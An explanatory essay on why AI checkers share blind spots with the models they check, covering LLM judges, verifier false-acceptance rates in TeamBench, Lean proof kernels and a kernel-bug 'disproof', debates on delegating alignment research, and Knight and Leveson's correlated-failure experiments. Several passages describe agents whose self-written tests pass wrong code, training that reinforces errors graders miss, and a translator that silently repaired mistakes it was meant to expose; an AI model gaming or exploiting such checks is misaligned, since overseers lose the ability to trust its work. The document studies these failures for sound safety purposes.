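# Shared blind spots between AI models and the checkers that evaluate them

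## What a check can and cannot show

AI models now produce more code, text and analysis than people can read closely, and other AI models, or programs that models wrote, now do much of the reviewing. These checks can give false assurance for two reasons. The checker may make the same mistake as the model it checks, and so approve it. Or it may compare the work with an answer key, test suite or specification that doesn't match what the user needed. Software engineers worried about both problems long before language models existed.

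In an invented example, a town council lets residents appeal a parking fine "within five days" of the notice, meaning calendar days. It asks an AI model for a program that calculates the last day for an appeal. The model interprets the phrase as working days, so for a notice that arrives on a Wednesday, the program gives the following Wednesday instead of Monday. A second model then writes tests for the program, but it interprets the phrase the same way, so its tests also expect Wednesday. The tests may be thorough, with cases for public holidays, leap years and notices that arrive on a Saturday. They all pass, yet a resident who relies on the program and appeals on Tuesday is a day late.

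The model that wrote the program is the *producer*. The *checker* (a "verifier" or "judge" in many papers) is whatever accepts or rejects the output, here the second model with its tests. The *reference* is what the checker compares the output with, here the expected dates in the tests. The *authoritative standard* is what finally decides whether the output is right. Here it is the council's own reading of its rule; elsewhere it may be a user's real requirement or the physical world.

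The passing tests show that the program matches the second model's interpretation of the rule. They would have failed if the program had crashed on 29 February or treated a public holiday as a working day. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a paper on software that AI agents produce, makes the general point that if a program and its tests come from one misreading of a specification, they can match each other while both differ from the specification. The paper also describes a failure that involves no misreading. A builder can implement the specification correctly but test only the behaviours it had in mind, so a later change that breaks something else will pass the tests.

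A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that the producer tends to make and the checker tends to miss. According to *Grading the Graders* (2026), which proposes a scale of verification levels for language-model reasoning, a checker cannot see its own blind spots, and running more tests of the same sort does not fix them. The paper also argues that a blind spot can be moved but never eliminated. Replacing spot checks with a formal proof, for example, shifts the doubt to whether the theorem states what its author meant. That claim is about checkers in general, and a council clerk who looked at a single test would catch this particular error.

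### Effort, information and authority

The clerk has a specific advantage over the second model, but people who argue for AI checkers often treat three different advantages as one.

Checking may take less effort than producing. Comparing one date with a calendar takes seconds, while writing the program that produced the date takes longer. But checking can also take more effort. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on handing research work to AI agents, argues that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. If that is right, people will find it hardest to check the tasks they most want to delegate.

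An easy check may also test the wrong thing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets two requirements for a check: it must have a known chance of exposing an error, and the person doing it must be able to carry it out. Its example is an organiser with a schedule that may contain conflicts. Questions about session topics may help the organiser understand the schedule, but they don't test whether it meets its requirements. Comparing the entries for one speaker's two sessions with the fixed records tests whether they overlap. If the list of requirements is complete, every conflicting schedule violates at least one of them. An organiser who picks one of twenty requirements at random and compares the records correctly therefore has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finding a violation. The second model's tests gave the council no such chance, because the misreading could not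 have made any of them fail.

A checker may have information that the producer lacked, such as the source document, the result of running the code, or the council's file of past appeals. In the example, the second model had only the same three words. Extra information can also do harm. Sion and April point out that giving test-writing to a separate agent reduces the overlap in errors only if that agent does not inherit the builder's interpretation, for instance by reading the builder's code, rationale or tests.

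A check also cannot settle whose reading counts. If the second model had taken "days" to mean calendar days, its tests would have failed, which would have been useful because somebody would have looked into it. But only the council can decide which model was right, and a stronger model has no more authority to decide that than a weaker one.

### How wrong is a passed answer?

A checker makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a wrong output and a *false rejection* when it fails a right one. Its *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, which statisticians may call specificity or the true negative rate. A checker with a catch rate of 70% accepts the other 30% of wrong outputs.

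Real checkers can be much worse than that. In *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents work in separate roles, a verifier agent passed or failed its team's work, and a fixed grading program scored the same work. Over 1,083 runs, the verifiers accepted 49.4% of the work that failed the grader and rejected only 6.6% of the work that passed. Results varied with the model: GPT-5.4 Mini was the best at telling good work from bad, while Gemini-3 Flash accepted 77% of failing runs. Stronger models have since appeared. Another 942 runs produced no verdict because of timeouts and other faults. Counting those as failures lowers the false-acceptance rate somewhat, but not enough to make these agents a working quality gate.

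A user with a passed answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is a different number from the checker's catch rate. Suppose the producer gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong, and the checker passes all 80 right answers and catches 70% of the wrong ones. The checker then rejects 14 wrong answers and passes 6, so 6 of the 86 passed answers, or 7.0%, are wrong.

Now suppose the 70% catch rate was measured on other people's errors, and the checker catches only 30% of this producer's errors. It rejects 6 wrong answers and lets 14 through, so 14 of the 94 answers that pass are wrong, or 14.9%.

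| | Wrong answers passed | All answers passed | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 100 | 20.0% |
| Catch rate 70% | 6 | 86 | 7.0% |
| Catch rate 30% | 14 | 94 | 14.9% |

The weaker check is still better than none, but a user who relies on the published catch rate will expect fewer than half of the errors that are really there. The pass rate rises from 86% to 94% as the checker gets worse, so anyone watching only the pass rate would mistake the blind spot for an improvement in the producer.

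In general, if *w* is the share of the producer's answers that are wrong, *c* the catch rate on those answers and *r* the false-rejection rate, then

share of passed answers that are wrong = *w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)]

With the *TeamBench* rates and a producer that is wrong 20% of the time, 11.7% of passed answers are wrong. The producer's error rate matters as much as the checker's accuracy. If a checker catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, but the producer is wrong half the time, 23.1% of passed answers are wrong.

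The hard number to obtain is *c* for this producer on this kind of task. Counting false acceptances requires knowing which of the passed answers are wrong, and anyone who could easily tell would hardly need the checker. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) gets around this with what it calls a wind tunnel. The experimenters give a model checker mathematics problems and the producer's reasoning, but withhold the correct answers. The checker has to judge as it would on a task with no answer key, and the experimenters then compare its verdicts with the correct answers. This measures the blind spot properly for mathematics, but applying the number to a legal memo or a parking rule assumes that it also holds there.

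### Verification and validation

Calculating any of these rates requires someone who knows which answers are wrong, and "wrong" can mean two things. Software engineers distinguish them with the terms *verification* and *validation*, which Barry Boehm defined in a 1984 article. In the definitions given in course slides from UC Irvine, verification determines whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements from the previous phase, while validation evaluates the software at the end of development for compliance with its requirements. The slides also phrase verification as the developer's question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

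The question of whether a product is the right one is broader than the formal definition of validation, because the written requirements may themselves be wrong. NASA's software handbook therefore applies validation to documents too. Reviewers ask whether a document defines the right behaviours.

Sion and April express a correct development as two conditions. Let *R* be what the stakeholders require, *S* the written specification, *W* the assumptions about the environment in which the program will run, and *P* the program. Then:

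- *P* ⊨ *S*: the program satisfies the specification.
- *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*: the specification, together with the assumptions, guarantees the requirement.

Verification concerns the link from *P* to *S*, and validation concerns the link from *S* to *R*. In the parking example, the specification said "within five days", the council meant calendar days, and the program failed to satisfy the specification as the council meant it. If the clerk drafting the specification had instead typed "five working days" by mistake, the program would satisfy *S*. Any competent checker that compared the program with *S* would then pass it, whether the checker was a person or a model from any company, and residents would still get the wrong date. The assumptions in *W* can also be wrong. If the program assumes that each notice arrives on the day the council posts it, it will start counting from the wrong day, even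 if it counts the days correctly.

A better comparison with the specification *S* cannot fix a fault in *S*, so Sion and April leave the gap between requirement and specification to a human. Before any code is written, this person approves a list of guarantees and the evidence each one needs. A verifier separate from the builder must then supply that evidence. AI papers often use "verifier" more loosely, for a checker that has no specification and relies on its own estimate of the right answer.

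### Where AI checks AI today

That is the usual position of an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades or ranks model outputs. Developers use LLM judges where no answer key exists or where grading by hand would take too long.

Models write unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program. Sion and April describe several systems built around these tests. CodeT ranks candidate programs by how well they agree with generated tests, and AgentCoder gives test design to a separate agent. At Meta, TestGen-LLM keeps a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Most generated tests fail at least one of these filters. The filters remove bad tests, but they also remove tests that fail because the existing program is wrong.

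Coding agents review their own work. In the typical workflow, as Sion and April describe it, one agent implements the specification, writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures, changes the code and reports that the change is ready. It stops when the tests pass. But tests sample a small part of the possible inputs, so the programs that pass far outnumber the correct ones, and nothing in the loop favours a correct program over an incorrect one that passes. The same problem arises on a larger scale in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the score comes from a second model or a test suite with a blind spot, training can strengthen the errors that the grader misses.

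*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in November that UK business leaders were using one AI to fact-check another. The survey behind the article, by the market research company GWI, found that AI is an everyday tool for 81% of UK business leaders, and that 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Some 26% reported financial losses as a result (the article calls this "more than half", evidently by mistake). These figures do not measure how often people cross-check AI outputs or whether cross-checking works.

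Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026) reports a June survey of just over 100 business users, who were asked how they had verified AI output in the previous 30 days. The most common method, reported by 37%, was putting the same question to a different AI, and 15% had re-run the same prompt in the same AI. Only 23% had re-derived the numbers from the source data, and 14% had done nothing they would call verifying.

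The survey also tested respondents by giving them an AI-written business summary with three real errors, along with the data needed to find them. 5% of respondents found all three errors, and 25% found none. Among those who engaged with the test, people who re-derive numbers from source data caught nearly three times as many errors as people who cross-check with another AI.

I would not rely heavily on any of this. Databox sells analytics software that connects AI to company data, so it has an interest in the finding. With about 100 respondents, the 37% could be off by about nine points either way even if the sample were random. People who go back to the source data may also be better with numbers. Databox asserts that a second chatbot shares the first one's training data and type of errors, but a survey of users can't test that. The survey does support the modest conclusion that asking another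 AI is already an ordinary way to check an AI's work, at least among business users of this kind.

### Four views of the problem

Researchers and engineers disagree about how useful such a check is. Some researchers argue that checking is easier than producing, so even an imperfect checker can improve on the producer's work. Others reply that models resemble one another, and that a checker similar to the producer will repeat its mistakes however easy the checking is. A third view, from software testing, is that a check is only as good as its test oracle, the source used to determine the correct output. If the oracle is wrong, a more capable or more independent checker does not help. Engineers of safety-critical software have long held a fourth view, that an organisation can make checking independent by separating people, methods, management and funding.

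These views can all be partly true, but they differ on questions that experiments can address. Experiments can test whether model checkers accept the mistakes that similar models make, whether panels of different models give independent opinions, and whether it helps to give the checker different information from the producer. They can also measure how often benchmark tests fail to match what the task required. Where a checker is biased, they can test whether a small set of trusted labels can correct it, or whether human reviewers can supply the independence it lacks.

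## The view that checking is easier than producing

Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one. A solution is right if it keeps the printed digits and every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, uses this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), an essay on tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code. Wei argues that any layperson can quickly verify that the site works.

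Wei does not think that checking is easier than producing for every task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem at a glance, and with thorough test cases, a reviewer can judge a program without reading it. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, but can then reuse them for any number of attempts. This works only if the key and tests are correct, and the test suites of AI benchmarks are often flawed.

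Wei's main interest is in training. What he calls the verifier's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easy to verify in this sense if it meets five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
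- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Speed, scale and continuous reward make a check useful for training, but only objective truth and low noise affect whether an answer that passes is right. "Noise" is a misleading word for some of a checker's mistakes because it suggests random errors, which average out over many attempts. If the checker always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, more attempts don't help.

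Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check, which optimises solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. Guess-and-check can work even when most guesses are wrong, but only with a very good checker. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts and keeps submitting until one passes. If the checker never rejects a right answer and catches 99% of wrong ones, the accepted answer still has a 49.7% chance of being wrong. If it catches 99.99% of wrong ones, the chance falls to 1.0%.

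### Quick checks in complexity theory

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has an exact version of the idea. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Formally, there must be a checking algorithm *V* and a polynomial *p* such that, for every input *x*,

*x* is a "yes" case ⇔ there is some *y* with |*y*| ≤ *p*(|*x*|) for which *V*(*x*, *y*) accepts

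The running time of *V* must also grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of *x*. For sudoku on grids of any size, *x* is the printed puzzle and *y* is a completed grid. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time without being given *y*. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a practical example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but anyone given the primes can confirm the answer in a split second.

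John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this argument covers only problems in NP, which by definition have easily checked solutions. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, writing a program that halts is trivial, but no general method can decide whether any given program halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that such examples compare producing an easy case with judging a borderline one. Making a pile of sand more than six inches tall is easy, and checking it takes precise instruments only if its height is very close to six inches, such as 6.0000001 inches. Whoever asked for the pile can then ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asked for a program that halts can say "try again" if they can't tell whether the one they received does.

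According to this reply, a checker doesn't have to be able to judge every output, because it can reject those it can't judge and leave the producer to supply something clear enough. This causes more false rejections, since some of the rejected outputs will be correct.

### Delegating alignment research

Jan Leike and Paul Christiano care about whether checking is easier than producing because AI systems might do much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. People could then benefit from work they could not have done themselves, as long as they could evaluate it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay on OpenAI's plans, Leike gave the relative ease of evaluation as one of five reasons for optimism. He later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research.

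In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike acknowledged exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's signature. Leike answered that the principle only has to hold for the tasks of interest, and that it does hold for academic research. But Leike has also called it an open question how much easier evaluation is without real-world feedback, such as when a reviewer has to judge code without running it.

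One argument in the wider debate is that human research also depends on checking being easier than producing. If recognising a good alignment proposal were as hard as devising one, people with good proposals would struggle to convince anybody. A possible answer is that evaluation might work for proposals from people trying to solve the problem, but fail for proposals that a more capable model has optimised to get a high score.

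### Formal proof

Mathematics offers the best case for the view. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, and the most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the small trusted program at Lean's core, called the kernel. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by a permitted rule from axioms, definitions or earlier results. For example, it accepts a step from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", but rejects that step if nobody has established A. The kernel applies the same check whether a person, a search program or an AI model found the proof.

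Producing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was about 500,000 lines long. Hales reports that in 2026 Anthropic's AI generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. No one could review that much mathematics line by line as fast as it now appears.

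On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

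1. The statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version and found that they were the same.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

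In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted every file on a second check. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. On 26 November Rubinstein reported that a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines had also passed checks by six kernels.

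Rubinstein used Claude Code to run the first check, so models from the same family helped both to produce the proof and to check it. That would be a reason for doubt in an ordinary review, but here the kernels, not the model, determined whether the proof passed, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the work. The check also did not require anyone to understand the proof first. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and does not prove any of them outright.

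Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because its kernel omitted a necessary check. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, but only because nanoda had a different bug. Separately written checkers had therefore made the deception harder, since the proof needed a second bug to pass nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

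Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of the report. Breitner later wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

### What the kernel cannot check

A kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. It cannot establish that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean. For the Riemann hypothesis, people could settle that by reading a very short definition, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number *s*:

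if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which Mathlib defines separately. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year before Alpöge released the proof, so the producer had not written its own reference.

A short statement can still be wrong. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof.

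Longer statements are harder to inspect. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. Of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did this, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked it could easily have assumed so.

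AI checkers can catch errors that specialists miss, including errors that Lean's kernel cannot detect. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote the main results of 50 papers in Lean by hand and reviewed them. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements, and the team confirmed and corrected the mistakes.

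AI translations have often gone wrong in the same way. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked AI systems to express 227 statements from university textbooks in Lean, without proving them. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced 198 statements that compiled. Two model judges rejected 67 of these, and a majority of human reviewers agreed that 54 of the 67 misstated the original. So at least 27% of the compiled statements differed in meaning from the textbook versions.

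According to one of the textbook statements, a nonempty set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. This is true, but the agent's translation of it is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets the translation's conditions without containing the identity.

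Access to Lean's error messages, without other tools, raised the number of the agent's statements that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number that the judges accepted from 45 to 127. It also raised the number that compiled but failed the judges' test from 9 to 76. The agent could revise a statement until it compiled, and some revisions changed the statement's meaning.

Newer models did much better. With a single attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra produced statements that compiled in 94.3% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 96.0%. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found only 4 real translation errors among them. However, Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

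A low average error rate may also mislead if the errors fall on the cases that most need checking. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, or 2%, but 22 of 117 incorrect steps, or 19%. Often the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, which left the matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean would not accept the step as written, so the system repaired it, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning, and thereby hid the mistake that the check was supposed to find.

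A similar problem affects written proofs. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system can change an argument while translating it into Lean, so Lean's acceptance does not show that the original argument was correct. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still proves the theorem it states, but it does not verify the written proof.

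### Flaws where nobody looks

With a formal statement, a reviewer at least knows what to read. Wentworth's broader objection is that people often don't know which properties to check. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, he would find flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and chair can hold someone's neck at an awkward angle. The person adjusts without thinking, and when their neck later starts to hurt, the cause is not obvious. Buyers overlook such flaws, so manufacturers have little incentive to fix them. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI.

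Some readers replied that Wentworth had changed the claim, since checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. They argued that sitting in a chair to see whether it is comfortable is easier than building one, and that a chair's hidden flaws count against the original claim only if building a better chair would be easier than noticing them. Wentworth answered that his argument did not require most important properties to be hard to check. If people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they cannot check, they cannot safely delegate the work of ensuring that property.

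The replies are right that checking is easier than producing, and this matters to someone deciding whether to make a thing or have it made. But someone who already has the thing and wants to know whether to trust it needs to know how many flaws the check misses, which the difficulty of making it doesn't show. Christiano's "try again" doesn't help either, because a buyer who hasn't thought about neck angles won't send the chair back.

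Wentworth also considers the problem of choosing the best refrigerator according to one's own long-term values. One reader objected that complexity theory does not apply to this problem because it is not yet formal. Given a formula for scoring refrigerators, a computer could score them all, but the hard part is writing the formula. Similarly, software tools can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but writing a specification that captures everything the user wants may take as much work as writing the program.

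### Two premises

The view depends on a complete criterion, meaning that any output that meets it is right in every respect that matters. The rules of sudoku are complete, and so is a formal theorem statement if it matches what mathematicians intend. Wei's website example is weaker because a layperson can see that photos load and messages arrive, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

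This view also requires a checker whose failures do not depend on the producer's. A bug in Lean's kernel, for example, has no particular connection with the mathematical mistakes a model tends to make. That could change if models learned to look for kernel bugs, though Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked.

Most AI checking today lacks this protection, and the volume of AI output is pushing more of the checking onto AI. Martin Monperrus, who writes about software engineering, argues that human reviewers cannot keep up with machines that produce work almost for free, and will end up approving it without really checking. He proposes having AI do both the writing and the reviewing. A second language model can keep pace with the first, as a proof kernel can, but its speed is no reason to expect it to make different mistakes.

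## The view that similar checkers repeat the producer's mistakes

In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voting program selects the majority output. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that separate teams would rarely put the same fault into their programs.

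If the versions fail independently, a vote among them is far more reliable than any single version. For example, if each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe some engineers' proposals to test safety-critical software without working out the correct outputs. The engineers would run two versions on many inputs and assume that both were right whenever they agreed. Business users now do much the same when they ask a second chatbot the same question and check whether the answers match.

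Real systems already relied on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 used two to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. But nobody had properly tested whether such programs fail independently. In two earlier experiments, the researchers had treated agreement between programs as proof of correctness, so they could have missed any error that the programs shared.

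### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, published their test in 1986. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in Irvine each wrote a Pascal program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

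The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs. For each input, a version had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, including the launch decision. They compared these results with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already run on several million test cases. A version failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the gold version's.

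Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, nearly ten times as many. The difference was far too large to be chance. The test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

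Studying at the same university does not explain the result, because versions from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine version on 936. They failed together on 325 inputs, although independent failures would have overlapped on only about two.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. Many of the others were slips, such as using the wrong array index. The shared faults were generally more obscure. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. It could do this by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer remembered only one of these two cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always on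 inputs where the first also failed.

Knight and Leveson suggest two reasons why so many of the remaining faults were shared. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Compilers and tests may also catch the random slips and leave the common misconceptions. If so, testing reduces the number of faults, but the ones that remain are more alike.

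Programs can also fail together without containing the same fault. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures, because certain inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution. Comparing two programs line by line and finding no common mistake therefore doesn't show that they will fail independently.

### The critics and the reply

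Avizienis, by then a professor at UCLA, and three of his former students disputed the experiment, arguing that it had not used N-version programming properly because the programmers were students doing a class project, the program was small and the testing was inadequate. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six versions in six programming languages. The team removed 82 faults before accepting those programs, and only one pair of the faults was identical.

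In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a count of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. They said they could find no evidence that the UCLA team had tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had run such a test on 20 programs from four universities, and it also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to differ.

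They explained that the 200 tests only controlled entry to the experiment and that the students had already tested their own programs. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. A plausible reason is that people who write tests tend to make the same errors as people who write programs. The two models in the parking example failed in this way, misreading "five days" in both the program and the tests.

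The reply is convincing on independence, but one of the objections matters more for checking than it did for voting. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, complained that Knight and Leveson had counted a system as failing whenever most of its versions were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable result has also failed. That is right for an aircraft in flight, but if the second program is only a check, two different wrong answers are useful because the disagreement alerts somebody. The number of inputs on which both programs fail is therefore an upper limit on the errors that comparing them would miss, though on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to launch, two wrong answers are always the same.

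The experiment also showed that redundancy can help even when versions don't fail independently. A single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. These figures are averages, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

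Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they studied, which was much smaller than most real systems. But their result has held up in other settings, including when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

### Why separate work does not give independent failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that if some cases are harder than others, we should expect even people who never communicate to fail on the same cases.

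Let *t*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen developer writes a program that fails on case *x*. If two developers work separately, the probability that both programs fail on that case is *t*(*x*)². To find how often both fail in use, average this over all the cases, giving more weight to those that occur more often. Writing E for the average, the variance of *t* is by definition E[(*t* − E[*t*])²], which works out as E[*t*²] − (E[*t*])². Therefore:

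probability that both fail = E[*t*²] = (E[*t*])² + Var(*t*)

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. So if some cases are harder than others, two separately developed programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

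Suppose many developers write the parking program, and all of their programs handle 99% of notices correctly. In the other 1%, the deadline falls after New Year, and half of the programs get it wrong. An average program then fails on 0.5% of notices. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one notice in 40,000. In fact, they both fail on one in 400, even if the developers never copied each other. When one program fails, the notice must be a New Year one, so the other program's chance of failing is 50% rather than 0.5%.

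Programs that rarely fail can still fail together much more often than expected. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no developer's program fails on about 99% of inputs, and only 10% of developers' programs fail on the hardest inputs. A single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. An engineer who assumed independent failures would conclude that five versions are enough to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes seventeen.

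If more than half of all developers would write a program that gets a particular input wrong, adding more program versions to the vote makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

Eckhardt and Lee used illustrative difficulty figures in their model's examples because they had no data to estimate them from. Measuring *t*(*x*) directly would require many developers to write the same program. The model's result is also an average over all possible pairs of developers, so a given pair's programs might still fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure how dependent two programs are rather than assume it.

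### Using different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both developers come from the same population, so the same cases are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the two programs come from different methods, for example different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, *t*_A(*x*) or *t*_B(*x*), and:

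probability that both fail = E[*t*_A *t*_B] = E[*t*_A] E[*t*_B] + Cov(*t*_A, *t*_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same cases. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than an independent pair would.

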